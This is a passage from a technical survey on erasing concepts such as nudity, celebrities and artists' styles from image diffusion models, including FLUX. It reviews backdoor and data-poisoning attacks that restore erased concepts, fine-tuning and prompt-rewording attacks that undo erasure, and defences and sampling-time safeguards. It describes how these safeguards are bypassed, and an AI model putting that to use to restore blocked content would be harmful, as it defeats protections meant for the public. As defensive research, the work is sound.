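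They planted such links in four ways. The simplest needs no access to the model: the attacker publishes pictures of the concept with captions that contain the trigger and waits for someone to train on them. The other three change the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices or the whole denoiser. The version that changes the whole denoiser trains the model, with weights $\theta$, to respond to the trigger $\dagger$ as a clean copy $\theta^*$ responds to the concept $c$:

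$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\dagger,t)\big\|_2^2$$

Two further terms keep the model's responses to other prompts and to the empty prompt unchanged, so that it behaves normally for everyone else.

Braun and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and MACE, along with RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn, which search for alternative inputs during training. The backdoor in the denoiser brought back erased objects in 71.6% of cases on average and 94.4% at most. For celebrities, the highest success rate of any variant was 82.5%. Mislabelled pictures alone brought back celebrities in up to 80.2% of cases and objects in up to 92.7%, and they increased explicit content as much as sixfold.

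One would expect this if erasure mostly blocks particular inputs, because a meaningless trigger can be far from any input the developer thinks to block. Adversarial prompt searches should have a better chance of finding the trigger, but they start near the concept's name and stop after a limited number of steps.

These backdoors are not evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because an attacker built them to survive erasure. They matter to developers who erase concepts from models that strangers have modified. Starting from the original publisher's weights rules out the three attacks that alter a model, but it doesn't protect against mislabelled pictures in the original training data.

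### Defences that anticipate fine-tuning

Li, Gu and colleagues designed their defence, ResAlign, to include later training in the erasure objective. It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal R(\theta)+\beta\big[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}})-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

The first term penalises harmful output before fine-tuning, and the second is a retention term like AdvUnlearn's. The third penalises any increase in harm when fine-tuning moves the weights to $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$.

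Calculating how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$ would normally mean storing every step of the simulated fine-tuning. ResAlign avoids this by assuming that fine-tuning finds a good solution close to where it began:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\rho}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

where $\rho$ sets how far the weights may move. The gradient then depends only on the end point. The program also varies the data, the optimiser and the type of fine-tuning from one simulation to the next.

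After ResAlign, the nudity rate was 0.1%. It rose to 1.9% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and to 6.9% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 10.4% and 29.8% for AdvUnlearn. Image quality stayed close to the original, with an FID of 18.2 against 16.9, and the model could still learn new subjects such as a particular dog. The erasure takes about an hour but needs a data-centre graphics card because memory use peaks at 56 GB.

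Most of the benefit came from varying the data in the simulated fine-tuning, since simulating one fixed kind does little to protect against a different one. Without the third term, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Simulating one fixed kind of fine-tuning lowered it only to 18.3%, while varying the data lowered it to 3.2%.

In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues propose a defence called SHACE, which freezes thirty of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, during erasure. To choose them, they fine-tuned the original model in several ways and selected the heads whose outputs changed least. They reason that these heads tend to return to their original behaviour during later training, so any erasure stored there would be lost.

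Several models had guns erased and were then trained with DreamBooth to generate a particular dog from four photographs. The table gives the percentage of images that showed a gun, with plain prompts and under UnlearnDiffAtk. The last three rows are versions of SHACE that freeze different heads.

| Method | Plain: before | Plain: after | Attack: before | Attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 20 | 51 |
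| UCE | 8 | 10 | 36 | 48 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 36 | 56 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| No frozen heads | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| Thirty random heads | 2 | 4 | 34 | 42 |
| Thirty least stable heads | 0 | 4 | 28 | 38 |

Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog was enough to make a model that had guns erased with ESD generate them again in about a quarter of its images. With UCE, fine-tuning barely changed how often the model generated guns from plain prompts, as in the resurgence experiments, but it made the model easier to attack.

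SHACE gave the best results under attack. Freezing some of the heads clearly helps, but the last three rows give little evidence that they must be the stable ones. With plain prompts, freezing random heads or even the least stable ones worked as well as freezing the most stable. Under attack, those two versions did worse mainly because they were already weaker before the fine-tuning. Their rates then rose by 8 and 10 points, compared with 6 for SHACE.

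Aladawi and colleagues add a short hardening step to a model that has already lost the concept. They choose harmless concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and record which directions in each layer those concepts use. They then continue the erasure training but remove the part of each update that lies along those directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them, the gradient $G$ becomes

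$$G_\perp=G-GP$$

This defence takes about six minutes, while an earlier one, Meta-Unlearning, reportedly takes about two hours. Meta-Unlearning makes related harmless concepts break down when someone tries to retrain the model on the erased one.

With hardening, Van Gogh's style no longer revived in the ESD-u model, and golf balls returned at stage 4 instead of stage 1. In the ESD-x model, golf balls still returned at stage 4. The classifier's peak rate for Van Gogh fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% that counts as revival. The reported rates fit a sample of 21 images, in which case one more recognisable Van Gogh would have pushed the rate over the threshold. The projection constrains only the developer's own updates, and whoever fine-tunes the model next can move the weights in any direction. It therefore does not provide the guarantee that Aladawi and colleagues claim, that later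 fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure.

Yuan and colleagues based their defence, DiMUM, on their explanation of why erasure fails. It trains the model to memorise substitute images for the erased concept's prompt, using an ordinary denoising loss that can converge to a minimum. They report that DiMUM withstands fine-tuning on unrelated images better than earlier methods.

None of these defences guarantees much protection against someone who trains on the erased concept itself. When Li, Gu and colleagues mixed unsafe pictures into the fine-tuning data, harmful output rose for every method, though more slowly for ResAlign. They consider perfect resistance very difficult and perhaps impossible, because a capable generator can learn the concept as a new task. Li, Xiong and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee for SHACE. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*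 (2026) found that defences meant to make harmful retraining fail become weaker when the attacker trains in a way the defender did not expect.

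## Erasing concepts from the transformer-based generator FLUX

Researchers have tested most of these attacks and defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, and many papers from 2026 still use those models. Newer generators work differently. The best studied is FLUX.1-dev, a model with public weights from Black Forest Labs that shares much of its design with Stable Diffusion 3. According to *GEM* (2026), which proposes an erasure method for the new design, erasure research has "struggled to keep pace" with the change.

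### What changed in the architecture

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use *rectified flow*, which joins each picture to its noise by a straight line. If $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ the noise and $s$ the noise level, from 0 to 1, then

$$z_s=(1-s)\,z_0+s\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-z_0$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $v$ instead of the noise. If a number in the latent is 1 in the picture and 0.5 in the noise, the velocity is −0.5 everywhere on the line from picture to noise. At $s=0.4$ the mixture is 0.8, and subtracting 0.4 × (−0.5) gives 1 again. A prompt still changes the prediction, so ESD's idea of training against that change also applies here.

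The denoiser is a transformer. It cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and puts the patches in one sequence with the tokens of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has separate cross-attention layers through which the image reads the text. In FLUX every token, text or image, attends to every other:

$$W_{\mathrm{attn}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\mathrm{text}}\\Q_{\mathrm{image}}\end{bmatrix},\quad K=\begin{bmatrix}K_{\mathrm{text}}\\K_{\mathrm{image}}\end{bmatrix}$$

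For a 512 by 512 pixel image, FLUX processes 256 text tokens and 1,024 image patches, which give an attention map with 1,280 rows and columns. Its first 19 blocks use separate projection weights for text and image, and the other 38 share one set. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the attention over ten prompts in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. Text shaped the image mainly in the first three sampling steps, and then the patches attended mostly to one another. When a related FLUX model edited an existing picture, that picture dominated most of the process, so a user can get around text-side erasure by supplying an image that already shows the concept.

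The text encoder has changed too. FLUX uses CLIP only for a coarse summary of the prompt and takes the detail from T5, a language model trained on text alone. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders.

### Which older methods stop working

UCE rewrites what the cross-attention layers return for a fixed word embedding. FLUX has no such layers, and its text tokens change from block to block as they mix with the image. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) places the equivalent edit in the layers that first project the text into the network, so the developer can control the text only as it enters. ESD-x and MACE also need different layers to edit. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE defend a model by training its text encoder, but the encoder they edit is CLIP. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten: Erased Rectified Flow Transformers Still Remain Unsafe Under Concept Attack*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025)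 report that optimising FLUX's CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on the output. (Their paper is unrelated to the backdoor study of almost the same name.) A developer would presumably have to retrain T5 instead of CLIP.

T5 also interferes with attacks that search for words. Jiang and colleagues built Ring-A-Bell's concept direction for nudity from 50 pairs of prompts and looked up the nearest words in each encoder's vocabulary. CLIP's nearest words were all about nudity, while T5's were "matter", "taking" and "according". Gradient-based searches still run, but a T5 prompt embedding has about 18 times as many numbers as a CLIP one, and optimising a single prompt takes more than 20 minutes.

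T5 does represent the concept, though. In *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) trained a small classifier on T5 embeddings of whole prompts. It reached 99.71% accuracy on more than 3,000 nudity prompts but wrongly flagged 11% of ordinary captions. They argue that T5 spreads a concept across the sentence, so a harmless word such as "woman" takes on meaning from the words around it. Removing one word's direction therefore leaves much of the concept in place. This hampers some sampling-time safeguards on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and FLUX's lack of ordinary classifier-free guidance hampers them too.

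### EraseAnything

In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented the first erasure method designed for these models. They found that FLUX still links words to places in the picture. The column of $W_{\mathrm{attn}}$ for "soccer" has high values where the ball is, and setting that column to zero removes the ball. But misspelling or repeating the word in the prompt brings the ball back.

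They therefore trained the model instead, using low-rank adapters on a small part of the attention weights, 3.57 MB per concept. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level erases, with two losses. One is ESD's loss with velocities in place of noise. (As printed, the formula subtracts a squared length from a velocity, which cannot serve as a loss, so this is the evident intention.) The other adds up the attention that goes to the concept's tokens, at positions $I$ in the prompt:

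$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{attn}}=\sum_{i\in I}W_{\mathrm{attn}}[:,:,i]$$

The program shuffles the words of each training prompt because the model might otherwise learn to ignore a position in the prompt instead of a concept. FLUX still generates much the same image from the shuffled words.

The upper level protects everything else. An ordinary training loss on a few pictures by the original model keeps the rest of the scene intact. A second loss compares the attention pattern of the erased word, $F^{\mathrm{un}}$, with that of a synonym, $F^{\mathrm{syn}}$, and those of $K$ unrelated words, $F^{k_i}$, which a language model chooses:

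$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rsc}}=\log\frac{\sum_{i}\exp(F^{\mathrm{un}}\!\cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)}{\exp(F^{\mathrm{un}}\!\cdot F^{\mathrm{syn}}/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar patterns. Gao and colleagues want the erased word to move towards the unrelated words and away from its synonym, but minimising the formula does the opposite. With three unrelated words at a scaled similarity of 1 and a synonym at 2, the loss is 0.10, and it rises to 1.10 if the synonym's similarity falls to 1. The fraction was probably printed upside down. *FlowErase-RL*, which also uses EraseAnything as a baseline, repeats the formula unchanged.

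In a test on celebrities, the two erasing losses alone left 15.3% of the erased faces recognisable, almost the same as the full method's 14.9%. The upper level mainly improved retention, from 82.1% to 88.5%.

Gao and colleagues then ran the 4,703 I2P prompts, counted NudeNet's detections at a threshold of 0.6, and measured quality on 10,000 COCO captions:

| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
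|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 521 | 22.69 | 29.91 |
| ESD | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| EAP | 386 | 22.30 | 29.86 |
| Ablating Concepts | 344 | 22.66 | 29.05 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |

ESD cut nudity by 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its original paper, but by only 16% on FLUX. UCE removed the most nudity, though it greatly reduced image quality. EraseAnything removed 67% and stayed closest to the original model.

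Gao and colleagues found FLUX's value projections too sensitive to train, so they adapted the older methods ESD, UCE and MACE to change the query and key projections instead. UCE normally edits keys and values, so it could no longer edit one of its two usual targets. This adaptation may explain some of the older methods' weakness on FLUX.

EraseAnything did worse in a later comparison. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) erased ten sets of three objects from FLUX. Averaged over the ten sets, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 21% of EraseAnything's images, 23% of ESD's and 2% of those from Ablating Concepts. It recognised the other objects 55%, 69% and 61% of the time, respectively. When several concepts were erased at once, EraseAnything therefore erased about as much as plain ESD but did more damage to the other objects. Gao and colleagues had warned that EraseAnything's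 effect weakens when a developer merges the adapters for ten or more concepts.

Other weight edits have followed. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2025) masks neurons instead of fine-tuning. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) erases many concepts with one adapter, and *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends EraseAnything to video.

### ReFlux and the attacks carried over from Stable Diffusion

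Jiang, Gao and colleagues developed ReFlux, an attack designed to restore concepts erased from FLUX. All the erasure methods they examined on FLUX lowered attention to the concept's tokens, whatever their training objective, so ReFlux raises that attention again. The attack is white-box and fine-tunes the erased model once for each concept.

Simply maximising attention to the concept's tokens ruins the picture. If those tokens hold a share $a$ of the attention, the gradient for a token with share $p$ is $p(1-a)$. This gradient fades as $a$ approaches 1, while the underlying scores would have to grow without limit for $a$ to reach 1. ReFlux therefore penalises large or sharply peaked attention. It also adds a reversed version of ESD's loss, like the one Liu and Zhang used on Stable Diffusion, and a term that keeps the rest of the scene stable. The attack trains the same kind of small adapter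 as EraseAnything, on the text side of the attention layers, so it changes the same part of the model.

The study used 109 I2P prompts for nudity and NudeNet with a detection threshold of 0.6. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild Reason2Attack, which uses a language model to reword the prompt, from its description. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
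|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 44.0 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 100 | 100 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 35.8 | 69.7 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1 | 27.5 | 73.4 | 85.3 | 87.2 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 32.1 | 60.6 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 29.4 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| ESD, strength 1 | 21.1 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 76.1 | 86.2 |
| ESD, strength 3 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 56.9 | 70.6 | 89.9 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 11.9 | 40.4 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

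Jiang and colleagues' claim that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion do poorly on FLUX holds for Ring-A-Bell, as the T5 comparison would suggest, but not for UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeds on between one and 21 fewer prompts than ReFlux. They explain that UnlearnDiffAtk often produces collapsed images that NudeNet flags anyway, and people who rated a sample of images preferred ReFlux's. But NudeNet scored both attacks, and the study gives no corrected rate.

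In the top row, both white-box attacks raised the *unedited* model's rate of nudity from 44% to 100%, so they make FLUX draw nudity whether or not the concept has been erased. Since the original rate on these prompts was only 44%, the 89% success rate against EraseAnything cannot come entirely from recovering what the erasure removed.

Of the attacks in the table, Reason2Attack is the most worrying for a hosted service because it needs no access to the weights. It uses a language model to reword requests, and it succeeded on 71.6% of prompts against EraseAnything and 67.9% against the unedited model. EraseAnything therefore showed no benefit over the unedited model in this test.

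The erasure methods removed little violence even before any attack. The unedited model's violence rate was 65.5%, and the erased models' rates ranged from 48.5% to 64.7%. For artists' styles, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D performed about as well as ReFlux. After EraseAnything, for example, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions for 28% of ReFlux's images and for 20% to 22% of the other two attacks' images.

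### The same attack on both generators

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, ran one attack (CSR) on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same prompts and detector. A frozen copy of the unedited model generates pictures of the erased concept. The erased model then learns to match the frozen copy's prediction on noisy versions of these pictures, with the prompt's effect amplified as in classifier-free guidance. The prediction is of velocity in FLUX.1-dev and of noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, they counted only detections in NudeNet's five most explicit categories. Success rates are in percent.

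| Erasure method | FLUX: no attack | FLUX: ReFlux | FLUX: CSR | SD 1.4: no attack | SD 1.4: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.5 | 3.5 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 35.8 |
| EraseAnything | 10.2 | 17.2 | 52.6 | 13.0 | 59.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 18.6 | 21.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 | 38.3 |
| EAP | 1.8 | 22.8 | 53.7 | 1.8 | 33.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 9.5 | 1.1 | 51.6 | 23.9 | 55.1 |
| MACE | 2.1 | 2.1 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 20.0 |

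The attack undid every erasure to some extent on both generators, taking about five minutes on FLUX. The methods ranked differently on the two generators, with MACE resisting the attack best on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and worst on FLUX. The methods were adapted for FLUX, so the adaptation may explain the difference as much as the generator does. Either way, a ranking from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is not a reliable basis for choosing a method for FLUX.

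The result is weak evidence that FLUX retains an erased concept, because the teacher still has the concept and supplies it at every step. When Tae and colleagues replaced the teacher's pictures of the concept with pictures of unrelated things, the attack's success rate against ESD on FLUX fell from 38.3% to 2.8%. The attack has little practical use, since it requires the unedited model.

ReFlux scored between 72% and 99% in its own paper but between 1% and 23% in Tae and colleagues' comparison. The stricter count explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since it lowered CSR's average on FLUX only from 68.0% to 50.5%. Tae and colleagues may also have run weaker versions of the rival attacks. In their tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3.5% of the time against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where earlier studies had measured 73% to 80%. Until someone else repeats the comparison, neither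 set of figures reliably measures ReFlux's strength.

### Tests still missing for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

The largest gap is the lack of tests with harmless fine-tuning. ReFlux and CSR both retrain the model towards the erased concept. There appears to be no published test of whether an erased FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 recovers a concept after training on unrelated pictures. Such training undid ESD almost completely on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even SHACE, the defence by Li, Xiong and colleagues, builds on the older kind of denoiser. People also fine-tune FLUX with small adapters, and this might easily disturb erasure methods that store their whole effect in a few megabytes of attention weights, though nobody seems to have measured it.

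Neither attack study includes a defence trained against adversarial inputs, such as Receler, RACE or STEREO. Neither uses Concept Inversion's reusable learned embedding, the completion, added-noise and classifier-guidance probes, or noise recovered from a picture. Some of these would need new controls, since a single T5 embedding gives the search 4,096 adjustable numbers instead of 768. The planted backdoors and the repeated-seed tests are also untried. The evidence for Stable Diffusion 3 is even thinner, since Jiang and colleagues show sample images of a restored Picasso style but no success rates.

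## Blocking a concept during sampling: SAFREE, Safe Latent Diffusion and their costs

Erasing a concept takes computing time once, and the edited model then runs at its usual speed. A sampling-time intervention adds computing time to every image the model generates, but the developer avoids retraining and can often change what the safeguard blocks by editing a list of words.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

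Schramowski and colleagues built Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) on classifier-free guidance. To the usual denoiser runs with and without the prompt, SLD adds a third, using a text $s$ that lists unwanted content. The default list has twenty terms, such as violence, nudity and theft. The difference between this prediction and the unprompted one points towards the unwanted content, and SLD subtracts it:

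$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma_t\big],\qquad \gamma_t=\mu_t\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,s)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

The weight $\mu_t$ has a separate value for each element of the latent and is zero wherever the image is not moving towards the unwanted content. The full method also carries part of each correction over to the next step.

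In the earlier example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2, the prompted one 0.8 and the guidance scale 7.5, which gave a result of 4.7. If the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.7, a weight of 1 lowers the result to 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.95, which removes most of the push towards the prompt. A weight of 0 leaves the result at 4.7.

Negative prompting is a similar method that takes less computation. It replaces the model's unprompted prediction with its prediction for the unwanted text, so each step still needs only two runs of the model. But it steers the image away from that text at every step, even when the image contains nothing to avoid.

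Both methods treat the unwanted content as a single direction. This works better for a cartoon character than for violence, which covers gunfights, riots and blood. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore learn sixteen vectors for each broad concept. Their program subtracts the prediction for the vector closest to the prompt, or does nothing if none is close.

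### SAFREE

SAFREE acts on the prompt's embeddings. The developer lists words for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$. These columns span a subspace, and SAFREE removes the part of a token's embedding $p$ that lies in it:

$$p_\perp=(I-P)\,p,\qquad P=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

For example, suppose the unsafe subspace is the line along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is (2, 1). The inner product of the two vectors is 2, so the unsafe part of the embedding is (1.2, 1.6). The remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the unsafe direction.

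Projecting every token would damage harmless prompts, so SAFREE adjusts the strength of its filtering in two ways. First, it projects only the tokens that carry much of the unsafe meaning. It finds them by masking one token at a time and checking whether the rest of the prompt moves sharply away from the unsafe subspace. Second, it uses the filtered prompt for more denoising steps the more that prompt differs from the original. SAFREE also reweights the attention between text and image during sampling.

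*SAFREE* (2024) reports that its method cut unsafe outputs by 48% on SDXL and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3. Nguyen and Patel attribute much of the Stable Diffusion 3 result to a negative prompt that SAFREE also uses there. Without a safeguard, Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts produced nudity in 83.9% of cases. SAFREE's projection alone lowered this to 76.8%, and adding the negative prompt lowered it to 58.1%. On FLUX, which does not use negative prompts, SAFREE reduced the rate only from 97.2% to 87.9%.

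### Steering with a detector or a classifier

SLD and SAFREE both describe the unwanted content in words. *Safe text-embedding guidance* (STG), from Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looks at the picture instead. At each step, the program estimates the finished image from the noisy latent, scores its safety with a function $g$, and moves the prompt embedding $c$ in the direction that raises the score:

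$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g(\hat z_0)$$

The developer sets the strength $\rho$ and a threshold on the safety score that decides which steps need a correction. For nudity, $g$ is based on the confidence of NudeNet, which also scored the main nudity test, so the results may overstate how well the method works. The violence test avoids this overlap because CLIP steered the images and GPT-4o judged them. On FLUX, the share of violent images fell from 89% to 30% at the strictest of three settings.

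CGCE, the classifier-guided method by Nguyen and Patel, checks the prompt before drawing starts. Its small classifier $f$, trained on 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without the concept, estimates the probability that an embedding $e$ contains the concept. Below 50%, the prompt passes through unchanged. Above it, the program repeatedly adjusts the embedding to lower the probability:

$$e\leftarrow e-\eta\,\frac{\|e\|}{\|g\|}\,g,\qquad g=a\odot\nabla_e f(e)$$

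Here $g$ is a weighted gradient, and the weights $a$ concentrate the change on the words most related to the concept. One or two adjustments are usually enough.

### Several kinds of harm at once

SLD's default list covers seven categories of harm, on the assumption that a longer list protects against more harm. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

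| What SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no safeguard) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| The matching category | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

With all seven categories in one list, SLD lost most of its effect on sexual prompts. Each category has its own direction in the latent space, and some oppose one another, so combining them in a single prediction partly cancels them. Steering away from hate alone slightly increased sexual content.

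The proposed remedy, conflict-aware guidance, computes a separate direction for each category at every step. It picks the direction with the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's direction, and SLD then steers away from only that category. On 3,443 prompts from the T2VSafetyBench benchmark, this lowered the share of harmful outputs from 25.2% to 9.8%.

Xiang, Hong and colleagues achieved about two thirds of that gain with no extra computation by replacing the default words with synonyms, which lowered plain SLD's harmful share to 14.8%. With the new words, conflict-aware guidance lowered it further, to 10.6%.

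The SAFREE version chooses the category whose removal takes the most out of the prompt embedding. It helped less, lowering the harmful share on the same benchmark from 41.5% to 37.5%.

### Running time

Ordinary guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, so 50 steps take 100 runs. Adding a third run at every step raises the total to 150 (50% more), and adding it at only half the steps raises the total to 125 (25% more). The increase in running time can be smaller, because encoding the prompt and decoding the image take the same time either way, and a graphics card may run several predictions in parallel.

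Measured overheads vary considerably. In the second and third rows, the baseline is a model edited with ESD, because it runs as fast as the original model.

| Study and setting | SLD | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 1.4, four images at a time | +44% | +47% |
| Nguyen and Patel: Stable Diffusion 1.4, one A6000 workstation card | +3% | +47% |
| Cai and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 30 steps | +27% | −9% |
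| Yang and colleagues: FLUX.1-dev, three RTX 4090 consumer cards | +63% | – |

SAFREE mainly edits text, using a projection that takes almost no time. A likely reason for its 47% is that it also makes three predictions per step, which *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) lists as one each for the original, filtered and empty prompts. The 3% for SLD and the apparent speed-up for SAFREE are harder to explain and may reflect differences in the code more than in the methods.

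On an H100 data-centre GPU, conflict-aware guidance with seven categories took 10.2 seconds per image, 2.58 times as long as plain SLD at 4.0 seconds. The paper's table gives 10.3 seconds, which fits the multiple better. Each added category requires another denoiser run per step, which adds about 1.05 seconds per image. If plain SLD's safety guidance adds the same amount, generation without any safeguard would take about 2.95 seconds, and plain SLD would increase that by a little over a third.

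Applying the same idea to SAFREE raised its time only from 3.9 to 3.98 seconds. SAFREE compares the categories in the text embeddings, so it needs no extra denoiser runs.

SLD slows generation more on FLUX because FLUX normally makes one prediction per step, with the effect of guidance trained into the model. When Yang, Li and colleagues ran SLD on FLUX with 854 sexual prompts from I2P, the number of images with nudity fell from 207 to 46, and the time per image rose from 19 to 31 seconds. Nguyen and Patel, however, write that this design makes methods like SLD fail on FLUX.

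Their own method, UVR, took 25 seconds for unsafe requests and 21 for harmless ones. In the first sampling steps, it searches for patches of the image that resemble stored examples of unsafe patches. It then weakens the attention that contributes to those patches and adds noise there, much as IRECE replaces part of a latent. The next table shows each method's results on 1,039 adversarial prompts.

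| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Images with nudity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 19 |
| SLD | 220 | 31 |
| ESD | 193 | 19 |
| UVR | 97 | 21–25 |

ESD was faster and slightly more effective than SLD here. UVR's advantage was larger when users asked a related FLUX model to edit a picture that was already unsafe. Without a safeguard, 402 edited images showed nudity, compared with 397 with ESD, 319 with SLD and 151 with UVR.

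### Memory

Na and colleagues measured memory use, time and resistance to Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Similarity compares each image with the one the original model generates from the same prompt, with 1 meaning identical. The three STG rows differ in how strongly and how often the method corrects the embedding.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Similarity | Seconds per four images | Memory (GB) |
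|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | – | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| SLD | 24 | 0.65 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| SAFREE | 64 | 0.73 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| STG, few corrections | 21 | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45.4 |
| STG, more corrections | 12 | 0.84 | 30.4 | 45.4 |
| STG, most corrections | 8 | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

STG uses more than five times as much memory as the original model. To measure how the embedding affects the safety score, it backpropagates the score through the denoiser, which requires keeping intermediate results in memory. Most consumer graphics cards don't have enough memory to run it.

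Storing numbers at half precision cuts memory use to 22.8 GB and the time with few corrections to 14.0 seconds. This is faster than the unprotected model's 15.8 seconds only because the unprotected model ran at full precision. A fair comparison would run both at half precision.

On FLUX, SLD added less than 10 MB to the 35 GB of memory that the model already needed. Judging by the figures for each model, SLD seems to have made its predictions one after another on FLUX, which takes more time, and in parallel on Stable Diffusion, which takes more memory.

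### Image quality and resistance to attack

Steering sampling more strongly away from a concept also disturbs unrelated images. Nguyen and Patel compared sampling-time methods with two weight-editing methods, ESD and STEREO, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates for nudity, in percent. MMA-Diffusion is a set of adversarial prompts designed to elicit nudity without explicit words.

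| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 97.2 | 63.6 | 16.79 | 31.31 | – |
| SLD, medium | 97.5 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 20.38 | 30.71 | – |
| SLD, strongest | 64.2 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 26.63 | 29.20 | 2.81 |
| SAFREE | 74.7 | 81.0 | 44.7 | 19.55 | 30.69 | 4.02 |
| CGCE | 3.9 | 27.5 | 1.9 | 16.10 | 31.03 | 2.76 |
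| ESD | 56.8 | 73.9 | 9.2 | 15.98 | 30.42 | 2.73 |
| STEREO | 4.2 | 28.2 | 7.9 | 17.98 | 30.16 | 2.72 |

At medium strength, SLD gives no protection against Ring-A-Bell and worsens FID. The strongest setting blocks more but has the worst image quality in the table. Its 21.8% attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk may be too favourable, because SLD's steering can hamper the search for adversarial prompts, as it did with P4D.

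CGCE resists these attacks about as well as STEREO, and its images follow ordinary prompts more closely. But an attacker who knew about the classifier could look for prompts that also keep its score low, which would be a harder test.

Studies disagree on whether SLD or SAFREE damages image quality more. Na and colleagues measured an FID of 24.3 for SLD and 28.4 for SAFREE, compared with 23.2 for the unprotected model. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 36.5 for SLD, 25.3 for SAFREE and 25.0 for the unprotected model. SLD's strength setting may explain much of the disagreement, given how much its FID changes between medium and strongest in the table above.

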